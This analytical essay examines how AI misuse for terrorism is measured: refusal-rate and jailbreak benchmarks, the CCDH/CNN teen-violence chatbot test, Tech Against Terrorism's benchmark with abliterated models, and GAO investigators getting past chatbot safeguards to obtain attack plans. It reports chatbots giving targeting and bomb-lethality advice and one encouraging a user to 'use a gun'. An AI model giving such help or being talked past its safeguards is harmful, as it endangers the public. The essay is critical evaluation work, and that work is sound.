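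This is rare direct evidence of why a group became interested in a weapon. Researchers usually have to guess, but here one of the group's leaders explained it in a private message that he had no reason to think the public would see. He said the claim that the weapons were easy to make had caught his attention.

But the memo is one man's account, written to win a colleague's support for a project. It also doesn't fit well with Salama and Hansell's dating of bin Laden's interest in chemical weapons to about 1994, when he was living in Sudan. But Zawahiri then led a separate Egyptian group, which joined forces with bin Laden's in 1998, so his "we" may not have included bin Laden's early efforts. The alarm also had real causes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and news of that attack could have interested al-Qaeda even if no Western official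 had commented on it. We also have no memos from groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them.

Even if Zawahiri was right about where his interest came from, the memo shows only that publicity affected what al-Qaeda wanted, not that it made the group more able to build anything. In the same memo, after reading most of a book on the subject, Zawahiri advised that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. Public warnings had persuaded him that the weapons were simple, but he still thought he needed an expert, which is consistent with Kenney's and Stenersen's work on the limits of written instruction.

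### Practical help and encouragement in English law

English courts have had to distinguish instruction from propaganda because Parliament created different offences for them. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online.

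In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a document falls under section 58 only if it is likely to give practical assistance to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. This excludes documents that simply encourage terrorism, such as a stirring sermon, even though a terrorist might find one "useful" in the literal sense for keeping up his resolve.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, narrowed the offence further in *R v G* (2009) by requiring that the information be, by its very nature, designed to provide practical assistance to a terrorist. The Lords reasoned that plenty of ordinary information, such as a published timetable, could help a terrorist, and Parliament can't have meant to criminalise everyone who has it. They also held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose. G was a prisoner with a mental illness who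 had gathered material to provoke the prison staff, and the Lords didn't accept that as a reasonable excuse.

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers publishing a statement that the public is likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, including some statements that glorify it. Section 2 covers distributing terrorist publications, which may either encourage terrorism or be practically useful for it. Under both sections, the person must intend the result or be reckless about it. Holbrook observes that someone can therefore commit the section 2 offence without being a terrorist in any conventional sense.

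Holbrook sorts extremist material into two overlapping categories, ideological content and what he calls actionable content. A political sermon is only ideological, a hobbyist's chemistry video is only actionable, and *Inspire* is both. Keeping a copy of such a magazine may be an offence under section 58 because of its instructions, and distributing it may be an offence under section 2 because of either its instructions or its ideological content.

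The line in *R v K* is close to the one between operational uplift and propaganda value, but the courts consider what kind of document it is, whereas a test of uplift measures what difference the document made. Section 58 has no baseline, so a manual counts even if anyone could find it with a search engine, and even if its owner already knew everything in it or could never have followed it. The 2006 Act explicitly makes it irrelevant whether anyone was in fact encouraged or made use of the publication. This makes sense for laws meant to let police step in before an attack, when there may be no difference to measure yet.

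The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same help. Section 58 would cover a bomb-making manual that an attacker could never have followed, but not a translated bus timetable, the sort of mundane help on CSIS's list, however much it helped him.

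## What refusal rates and harm scores count

Like section 58, the most common AI misuse tests have no baseline. They reduce a model's answers to a single figure, such as a refusal rate or a harm score.

### From request to percentage

Testers assemble a set of requests that the model ought to decline. They send these to the model, either unchanged or with a jailbreak, which is any method of getting past a model's safeguards. A person, a simple program or another language model then judges whether each answer was a refusal, or how harmful it was. The testers average these grades into a refusal rate or, in research on jailbreaks, an "attack success rate". "Attack" here means an attempt to get past the model's safeguards, so the rate doesn't measure how often a terrorist plot would work.

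The choice of requests can distort the result. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, reviewed the request sets researchers were using and found many poor requests. In AdvBench, a popular set, 24 of the 520 requests were for bomb-making instructions, so a model that handled this topic badly lost marks 24 times. Another set included a question, which GPT-4 readily answered, about a drug that is legal in many places. A third included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons. An invented reply to that request might sound terrifying, and an ordinary grader could not tell that it was false.

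Souly and colleagues built a replacement, StrongREJECT, with 313 requests that leading models refused and that had checkable answers. They chose questions for which someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This made grading easier, and publishing the models' answers would not spread dangerous knowledge. Because of that limit, a top score shows only that a model gave an answer the user could have put together in an hour online. The requests fall into six categories, including violence, illegal goods, hate and disinformation, so the average score combines results for practical instructions and offensive writing.

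### What graders reward

To test automatic graders, Souly and colleagues collected answers from four models, using 17 jailbreaks and 60 of their requests. Five paid labellers scored how fully each jailbreak had succeeded, and the researchers took the median as the true score. They compared the graders' scores with these medians for 1,361 answers.

| How the automatic grader judged an answer | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
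|---|---|
| Searched for phrases typical of a refusal | +0.48 |
| Had a language model decide whether the answer was a refusal | +0.35 |
| Had a language model look for harmful information of a given kind | +0.23 |
| Had a language model rate how harmful the answer was | +0.21 |
| Had a language model rate how far the answer broke ethical, legal or safety rules | +0.15 |
| Used OpenAI's filter for unsafe content | −0.16 |
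| Used a model trained for the purpose by the makers of HarmBench, another test | +0.01 |
| Used StrongREJECT's own scoring instructions | +0.01 |

The graders that checked only for refusals overstated success the most, because they gave full credit to any answer that wasn't a refusal, including nonsense. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search also tended to rank jailbreaks that people had found less effective above the better ones (a rank correlation of −0.39). Other graders gave credit for toxic language or a compliant tone. Souly and colleagues reproduce one answer that opens with a villain's laugh and an eager promise to help but contains nothing the attacker could use.

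An earlier paper reported a 43 percent success rate for one jailbreak against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an answer that looked like bomb instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried the method and read GPT-4's full answers, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent, with nothing usable about explosives. Phrase-matching can also make the opposite error, counting hedged compliance as a refusal because the answer opens with a warning.

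StrongREJECT's grader is a language model that first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal makes the first term zero, so the score is zero however detailed the text. A willing answer that is completely specific but only half convincing gets 0.75. This improves on counting refusals because a vague answer scores little. But under the scoring instructions, reprinted in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), accuracy has no separate mark. The grader should mention any errors in its written reasoning and give the higher rating when in doubt. A confident, detailed mistake can therefore score well if the grading model doesn't recognise it. Agreement with the labellers doesn't rule this out,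 because they also judged the answers by reading them.

### Whether the answer is right

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were also making the models' answers worse. They couldn't test this by sending jailbroken requests to an ordinary model, because a low score could come from either the model's safeguards or a drop in its ability. So they ran two experiments in which safeguards would not affect the score. In one, they used 37 jailbreaks to send the harmful requests to Dolphin, whose makers had trained away its safeguards. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

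This was a tendency across methods, but some jailbreaks got past the safeguards with little loss of answer quality. Against three ordinary models, the best single method scored about 0.74 on average. If an attacker could pick the best of the 37 methods for every request, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. That range overstates what an attacker could achieve, because taking the highest of 37 scores also selects the grader's most generous mistakes. A novice would also have to recognise the best answer, which the men in Ohio couldn't do with their manuals. Still, the loss of quality was clearly no substitute for working safeguards. These results come from models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may lose more or less quality.

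In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), researchers at the networking company Cisco, assessed accuracy differently. They complained that existing tests of help with hacking either used requests no real attacker would type or had no correct answers to grade against. They wrote 100 narrow technical questions of the kind that come up during an intrusion, many of which a system administrator might also ask, and checked the answers automatically by looking for the necessary facts or running the code. For comparison, they also wrote versions that stated the harmful aim openly and took requests from two public tests.

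| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with HarmBench's hacking requests | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Complied with requests from CyberSecEval 2 | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Complied when the harmful aim was stated | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Complied with the technical questions | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Answered the technical questions correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |

On this evidence, a compliance rate depends as much on the requests as on the model. Claude looks strict in the first row and ready to help anyone in the fourth. Both impressions are somewhat misleading, because the HarmBench requests are openly criminal, while answering an administrator's question is often appropriate. In the last row, GPT-4 complied almost every time but was right about half the time, so a high compliance rate doesn't mean the answers are useful. These accuracy figures are rough, since the set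 is small and a search for expected words can miss a correct answer. They also come from 2024 models, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected later ones to do better.

### Why a working capability may not be a risk

Even accurate help may not matter much to an attacker. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use a standard risk assessment scheme, which identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard but only partly indicates how often it will occur. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on whether it saves money, lets them work on a larger scale, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are and whether the tool lets them do something new.

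Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages. Language models write fluent phishing emails, and researchers had put a lot of effort into measuring how well. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that writing the emails was never what held attackers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test that scores polished emails higher may be measuring something those scammers don't want.

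They judged chatbot help with hacking questions to be a moderate risk with the models of the time, despite compliance rates above 90 percent. They said they would worry more about a freely downloadable model that had no safeguards and answered many more of the questions correctly. Their more durable recommendation is that testers provide a baseline that includes the tools attackers already use.

They discuss the obvious objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up. A broad set of capability tests would then be a useful early warning, even if most of the abilities never cause trouble. They accept that their own scheme probably leaves out important factors, but reply that defenders can't work on everything at once. Both positions seem reasonable, as long as people treat the early warning as a sign of what a model can do and not as a forecast of attacks.

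### Ten chatbots and two invented teenagers

The best-known recent test of whether chatbots help users plan violence came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that they tested the free versions of ten chatbots between 5 November and 11 December 2025. The researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, in 18 scenarios that included school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

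Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that in each conversation, the boy hinted in two messages that he had violence in mind and sought practical help in two more. The researchers tried each combination twice, which gave 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that Perplexity helped every time, Meta AI in 97 percent of answers, DeepSeek in 96 percent and ChatGPT in 61 percent. Claude refused 68 percent of the time and Snapchat's My AI 54 percent. The "eight in ten" headline depends partly on the researchers' choice of half as the threshold. My AI refused about 39 of 72 times, so a few different answers could have changed the headline to nine in ten.

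The help that the researchers counted as "actionable" included advice on "locations to target" and "weapons to use", according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026), which quotes the study. They sorted the answers into three groups, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. In the American tests, 76 percent of answers were helpful, 20 percent were refusals, and the remaining 4 percent were neither.

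"Actionable" covers very different kinds of help. ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus, which a boy could find with a search engine in a minute. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave specific advice on making a bomb more lethal, which is more serious, but the answers alone don't show how much that advice would add to a search. The share of actionable answers can be used to rank the chatbots, but it can't measure operational uplift without a baseline.

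The study is more useful for measuring disposition. Many of the final questions would have been harmless from a stranger, and the answers were troubling because of the conversation before them. Claude, for example, declined one request for shopping advice because of the pattern in the boy's earlier messages. The test therefore measured whether a chatbot noticed signs of violent intent and changed its behaviour, which a list of isolated requests can't measure.

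The researchers also recorded encouragement separately from practical help. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases. In one, it told the user to "use a gun" on a health insurance executive. This adds almost nothing to a person's ability to commit violence but might push them towards it, so it belongs with propaganda value. DeepSeek ended its advice on rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Several outlets quoted this sign-off, which is the most shocking part of the answer but contains no information.

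Discouragement was also separate from refusal. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its answers, more than it refused, so at least six answers must have argued against an attack without refusing. A refusal rate alone would not distinguish a chatbot that declines without comment from one that tries to talk the boy out of an attack.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said that the tests used an older model. Meta argued that simulated conversations don't reflect how people use its products, though it also said it had fixed the problem. Meta's argument is about how often such conversations happen, so it is a weak defence of what the chatbot said in them.

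By October 2026 the result was being used as political evidence. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, testified to the New York City Council, and *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the group's account, gives its finding as "8 in 10 helped plan violent attacks". A listener could easily take that as a measure of how much danger chatbots add. The following month, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported a similar test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Four leading chatbots initially refused but then supplied information for hypothetical attacks, so a test that stopped at the first refusal would have counted the safeguards as successful.

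### One score for several things

Many other language-model benchmarks have the same problems as misuse tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to misuse, for construct validity. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers cite "harmlessness" as an example of a concept without an agreed meaning. A test of it might be about insults, incitement or instructions, and two testers can use the word for different things without noticing.

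In 61 percent of the benchmarks, the thing being measured had several parts, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. A misuse test that did this would score requests for propaganda separately from requests for practical help, and willingness separately from accuracy. StrongREJECT's formula partly separates willingness from accuracy, but its final score combines them. A score of 0.5 might come from a model that refuses half the requests and answers the rest perfectly, or from one that answers every request half-convincingly. The first model is more worrying if an attacker can simply ask again.

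Only 32 percent of the benchmarks included a comparison with human performance, and 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. For CCDH's 72 answers per chatbot, a simple calculation gives Claude's refusal rate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the answers came in pairs from the same conversations and the researchers repeated each scenario. This uncertainty matters when comparing My AI with ChatGPT, but not when comparing Perplexity with Claude, whose refusal rates are much further apart.

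The review's benchmarks came from conferences up to 2024, and when two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well on how to classify it. But a misuse score with no clear definition and no comparison with people is a problem whatever the exact percentages are.

### What refusal rates are good for

Refusal tests are cheap and quick. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, while the Amazon study of attack plans needed 527 participants and a panel of specialists. A developer can't repeat such a trial for every small update, but can run a refusal test each time and catch a safeguard that has stopped working. Outsiders can do the same. CCDH says it tested an OpenAI model that the company had presented as safer and got worse results than before.

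The tests also measure whether a model agrees to help, which matters in its own right. Ahmed said that the requests in his group's study "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, the assistant should likewise refuse if a user wants help with illicit behaviour. By that standard, a model that agrees to help an avowed attacker has failed, however poor its help. Bad advice is only temporarily reassuring, since the next model may be just as compliant and more knowledgeable. Even useless advice may also make a hesitant person more confident in their ability to carry out an attack.

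Comparing refusal rates can also show what developers could achieve. *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks* (Desmarais, 2026) reports Ahmed's argument that refusals by Claude and My AI prove effective safeguards exist and that other companies lack the will to use them. Ahmed may be too quick to blame a lack of will, since companies also differ in how often they are willing to turn away innocent users. But technical difficulty alone can't easily explain the gap between 68 percent and zero.

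This defence is strongest when the user has made a violent purpose clear and much weaker when the request is ambiguous. A model could also get a perfect refusal rate by declining everything. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusing their technical questions would often be an overreaction, because a chatbot can't tell an intruder from an administrator without knowing more about who is asking.

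## Comparing an answer with what ordinary search provides

A refusal test can show that a chatbot answered a dangerous question, but not whether its answer was better than what the user could have found without it. Some testers therefore compare the answer with web search results. This comparison costs far less than a human uplift trial because it needs no volunteers, but the result depends heavily on how the testers set up the search.

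### Choosing the searcher

Suppose a chatbot gives someone a good page of advice on repairing the bellows of an old accordion. A beginner who searches the web for five minutes may find only shops selling new accordions. A retired repairer who searches for an afternoon may find a scanned manual and a forum post about fixing the same fault. The same chatbot page gives a large uplift over the first search and none over the second.

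Testers who use a search baseline must decide who is searching, with what skill and for how long. Almost any model will look dangerous compared with a short search by a beginner and harmless compared with a long search by a specialist. Real attackers include both beginners and specialists, so either choice can be reasonable, but the result applies only to people like the searcher the testers chose. Search time is the hardest of these to set. A chatbot answers in seconds, while Breivik claimed to have spent 200 hours studying instructions. Someone that patient has a much stronger baseline than a teenager who gives up after one page of results.

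Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above their results. A tester can exclude this summary from the comparison to measure what AI in general adds, or include it to measure what a chatbot adds for someone who already has a modern search engine. The second figure will usually be smaller.

The testers then have to grade the difference. They might count the correct facts in each text, judge which text is more useful overall, or ask only whether the answer goes beyond the search results. A yes-or-no grade gives one extra detail the same weight as a saving of several months' work. All these methods also compare two texts, while operational uplift is a difference in what a person can do. A tidy answer may score higher than the search results and still leave the reader unable to do the work, for the reasons Kenney gave. A search can also lead to help that a comparison of texts would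 miss, such as a patient teacher on a forum.

### The July pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit behind the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, used a search baseline in the pilot it published in July 2026. It listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI (its press release gives 151) and tested 26 of them. The testers put English-language questions to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model. Four were closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. The other 23 were open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Two of the open-weight models had been "abliterated", or altered to remove their capacity to refuse.

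The testers asked each question once. They didn't follow up, try again after a refusal or use a jailbreak. They did vary the reason given for asking, so that some questions stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose and some claimed to come from a researcher.

For the baseline, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person might find in public sources in a comparable time. The testers then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. This comparison is stricter than one with a confused beginner. But if "comparable" means about as long as a chat session, the search is a weak baseline for a plot that takes months.

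Full refusals made up 57 percent of the responses and hedged compliance 15 percent. The remaining 28 percent fell into smaller categories. The testers judged that about a third of all responses gave usable uplift beyond what a web search easily finds. Since full refusals give no uplift, roughly three quarters of the other responses must have done so. We can't determine from these percentages whether the models were very good at providing uplift or the search baseline was easy to beat.

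The result is a third of responses, not a third of models as some summaries have reported. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information. Nine of them also gave at least one answer that the testers considered technically accurate and usable. The other six did not, so going beyond what a search provides didn't always mean giving an attacker something that would work.

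The overall figures also depend on the mix of questions. Models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection) and about planning by AI agents. The same models would have refused about 68 percent of a set with three explosives questions for every one about operational security, and about 45 percent of a set with the reverse ratio. Tech Against Terrorism takes the unevenness as a sign that developers trained their models to refuse the most recognisable threats. That seems likely, though some questions about secrecy also resemble ones that journalists or abused spouses ask, which a developer might reasonably want a model to answer.

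The two abliterated models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, also affect the average. If every model got the same number of questions, leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate from 57 to about 61 percent. It could also lower the share of responses with usable uplift to about 28 percent, which is still a lot for models with their safeguards intact.

Changing only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. The question's technical content, the model's knowledge and what a search engine would have found all stayed the same. Measured uplift will still tend to rise with compliance, because a refused question counts as no help. An uplift figure for a model with working safeguards therefore partly measures its willingness to answer. The research version is probably closer to real misuse, since someone planning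 an attack has good reason to lie about their purpose.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism and directs the benchmark, regards all the figures as lower bounds, because the testers stopped after one question and a real user would keep trying. This is a good argument about compliance, since GAO, the US agency whose tests are described later in this section, got past refusals by persisting. It is a weaker argument about uplift, because a persistent person would also search for longer and find more. The figures also depend on graders' judgements, which Souly and colleagues found can be too generous.

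Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two abliterated models and two from the French company Mistral ranked least safe. With about 90 responses per model, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of models with similar scores is unreliable. Falcon3's high rank shows that open-weight models can be as cautious as closed ones, at least until someone modifies them.

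### A pass mark for 130 models

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported in October on a much larger run, in which Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. Three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave even "one complete, specific answer" on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored under 90 on the benchmark's 100-point scale.

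The October finding that three fifths of models failed is hard to compare with the July pilot, in which a third of responses gave usable uplift, because one figure is a share of models and the other a share of answers. Together they don't show that chatbots became twice as dangerous over the summer. If ten models each answer 100 questions and six of them give one forbidden answer each, 60 percent of the models fail, although only 0.6 percent of the answers are bad.

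The first half of the rule also makes failure more likely as the test gets longer. If a model gives a forbidden answer with probability *p* on each mass-casualty question, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* of them is:

$$P(\text{no forbidden answer}) = (1-p)^n$$

A model that slips on average once in 100 questions would get through 50 questions without a slip about 61 percent of the time, but through 200 only about 13 percent of the time. It might therefore pass a short test and fail a long one.

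Such a strict rule makes sense because an average can hide a rare but very serious answer, and an attacker may need only one. But as worded, the rule has no baseline, so a complete, specific answer fails the model even if the same explanation is in a public library. A model could also pass with a score of 92 while giving some users real help on less spectacular subjects, such as moving money. A developer can use the rule to decide whether a model is fit to release, but not to measure how much more an attacker could do with the model.

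The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after abliteration, which removes refusals. Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything, and Hadley notes that it can even make the model perform worse. The score therefore fell because the modified model will answer almost anything. To find out whether its answers are any good, an evaluator would have to check them for accuracy and compare them with search results. A small model that agrees to everything may be less useful to an attacker than a much larger one that occasionally complies.

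All the abliterated models in the October run failed, so the three-in-five figure also depends on how many of them were in the sample. Such models are easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hadley said many open models "have already been broken" and that nobody had noticed. The Express Tribune reports that the researchers found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models they had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Hugging Face said it moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research.

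### Whether encouragement counts as uplift

Hadley defines uplift as the gap between what a model provides and what a person could put together from public sources. He also describes it as how much closer a response brings someone to a result they couldn't have reached as quickly or reliably, or at all, without the model. His pilot measured uplift by the first definition, which compares texts rather than the outcomes people reach.

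He says clearly that confident nonsense provides no uplift, which rules out much of what earlier graders rewarded, such as the villain's laugh that Souly and colleagues reproduced. But he calls for accuracy checks specifically on weapons topics, so it is less clear what would rule out confident nonsense on other topics, such as avoiding surveillance.

Hadley extends this idea in his reply to people who say the information was online anyway. He thinks they imagine a single paragraph that turns someone who can't build a weapon into someone who can. He considers a long conversation with a person who is radicalising himself the more realistic danger. A model that refuses to give instructions might still sharpen that person's reasons for choosing a target, correct a mistake, ease his doubts, or make him feel that someone takes his project seriously. Each contribution is small, but Hadley expects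 them to add up.

Correcting a person's mistake can make him more able to carry out an attack, which is operational uplift, while easing his doubts makes him more willing, which is propaganda value. If both count as uplift, the rule about nonsense no longer holds, because a warm but completely wrong answer can ease doubts as well as a correct one. The useless but friendly guide that raises a beginner's confidence would provide no uplift under Hadley's definition but some under his argument about long conversations.

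Hadley has a reasonable case for considering them together. Someone who wants to prevent attacks cares about how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt, and both willingness and ability affect that. The health-research model that Lemieux and colleagues applied to *Inspire* likewise treats information, motivation and skill as parts of one process. Encouragement may also lead to skill indirectly, because tacit knowledge takes persistent practice. The two men in Holbrook's case seem to have let their experiments lapse. A companion who kept urging them on might have got them back to work, and they might have learned something.

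But this is a reason to study both effects, and one number can't show which of them occurred. The remedies also differ, since a developer can remove a model's dangerous knowledge and leave it just as encouraging, or make it discourage violence without changing what it knows. Hadley himself recommends measuring disposition and uplift separately, because a model that agrees to help but answers badly differs from one that refuses reliably. The same reasoning supports measuring encouragement separately.

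Encouragement also needs a different baseline. A search engine is a fair comparison for facts, but a lonely sympathiser looking for approval would probably turn to a forum, a chat group or a preacher's videos. A chatbot may be less persuasive than these, or it may be more persuasive because it is always available. The July pilot couldn't have measured how encouragement builds up over a conversation, since its conversations ended after one answer.

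### Four attack plans in under twelve hours

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested something closer to a long conversation. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly used four chatbots to plan attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the study, which GAO released in November 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators consulted experts and then chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They picked the four most-used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Every platform's safeguards reacted, in ways that included refusing, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators got past them with well-known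 techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one expert was a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. This check is better than those in most chatbot tests, because a grader who only reads an answer can miss that a plan would fail at the actual location. Still, nobody carried out any of the plans, so the verdict, as in Amazon's trial, was a specialist's judgement of a plan and doesn't show whether a novice could have followed it.

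The study is more useful as a test of safeguards than as a comparison of chatbots. ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment once with each platform and didn't reveal which platform had produced which plan. All four attempts succeeded, which would happen about 6 percent of the time even if each had only an even chance of success. Judging by Bot Mutiny's account of GAO's table, the plans weren't equally complete. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

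GAO's statement about uplift is more cautious than the headlines were. GAO found that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about speed needs a baseline, and GAO's summary of its findings doesn't mention a second team that planned the same attacks with only a search engine. Unless the investigators timed such a team, "weeks or months" is an estimate.

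The size of the uplift depends on that estimate. If planning without AI takes two working weeks, or 80 hours, finishing in 12 hours is more than six times as fast. If a competent investigator could do it in two eight-hour days, the chatbot saves four hours. GAO's comparison may well be right, since finding and combining scattered information is slow. But its investigators were experienced and had a clear assignment. GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and a beginner might have taken much longer or given up when the platform suspended their account.

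Senator Hassan drew a stronger conclusion. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, quotes her as saying that unless Congress acts, it is "a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She planned hearings for January 2027. Her forecast may be correct, but the tests stopped before the stages where many plots fail. The men in Ohio and the two in Holbrook's case all had instructions and got stuck on what to do with them.

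GAO redacted specific results to prevent misuse, but its main finding was public, and news reports repeated that popular chatbots can plan an attack within hours. In a 1999 memo, Zawahiri wrote that public warnings that some weapons were easy to make had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to them. A warning about chatbots could have a similar effect on someone who hadn't thought of using one, even if the chatbot turned out to be little help. This isn't a reason to keep such findings secret, since legislators can't respond to a problem they don't know about.

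### The objection that it is all on the internet anyway

Sceptics often object that anyone motivated enough could find the same information with a search engine. GAO's finding that nothing was new supports them, and so does Reed and Ingram's similar observation about jihadist magazines. If the objection is right, a test that counts dangerous facts in a chatbot's answers mostly measures what the chatbot learned from the web.

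The usual reply is that a chatbot saves time, which matters if planning is what holds attackers back. A would-be attacker who needs months to plan may lose interest, argue with his friends or come to the attention of the police. If a chatbot shortens the planning to a day, some people could plausibly finish who would otherwise have given up. But planning may not be the main obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspected that writing the emails had never been the hard part of phishing. Similarly, someone who gets a plan in 12 hours may still need months to obtain materials and practise, so the faster planning would make little difference to the total time.

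Hadley puts more weight on synthesis. He distinguishes between an old manual being available online and a model privately recreating it, adding technical information and coaching the reader along the way. Holbrook's case supports him, since the two men had plenty of documents and still went looking for answers to basic questions. Choosing the right page out of thousands is an obstacle for people who don't know where to start, so an answer that does this for them can give uplift even if every sentence in it is already public.

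By the same argument, people who are good at searching should get less uplift. An experienced chemist, for example, can already tell which of ten pages is reliable. A "competent person" baseline can therefore understate what a chatbot adds for a beginner. It can also overstate what the beginner could do with the answer, because the work may require the same skills the beginner lacks for searching.

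Depending on its accuracy, a model can be more or less useful than ordinary search. Salama and Hansell found that al-Qaeda's published instructions for weapons of mass destruction couldn't have taught anyone to cause mass casualties. If much of what is online is wrong, a model that is usually right gives its user something valuable, even though the correct information was also online. But a model can also repeat errors it learned or add its own, and present them as confidently as it presents correct information. A person comparing several web pages may notice that they disagree, which is not possible with a single answer.

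*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a more orderly way to have this argument. Its framework has six steps for assessing the marginal risk of an open-weight model, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. An analyst first describes a specific threat, the risk that already exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

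They applied this to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research at the time was not enough to determine the marginal risk. They also found that people who disagreed had often looked at different steps. One researcher might show that a model produces dangerous text, another might reply that the text is online, and a third might add that the attacker would still have to get past the police, and all three can be right. Their conclusion was based on the evidence available in early 2024, and both the models and the tests have changed a great deal since.

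The steps on defences cover the chance that someone notices and stops the user, which a search baseline leaves out. An answer far better than a search may still add little risk if a supplier reports the suspicious purchase that has to follow. Helping the user avoid being noticed may add some risk, even if the answer is no better than a search. GAO's accounts of refusals and suspensions are relevant because a company that runs a closed model can see what its users ask and cut them off, but nobody can do this to a person running an abliterated model on his own computer.

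If a persistent user can get a feasible plan from the most popular closed chatbots, as GAO's result suggests, an open model adds less to what he can find out. But an open model can still offer secrecy, and its developer can't withdraw it after discovering a problem. Hadley's worry about abliteration rests largely on this permanence, which comparing the model's answers with a search engine's wouldn't measure.

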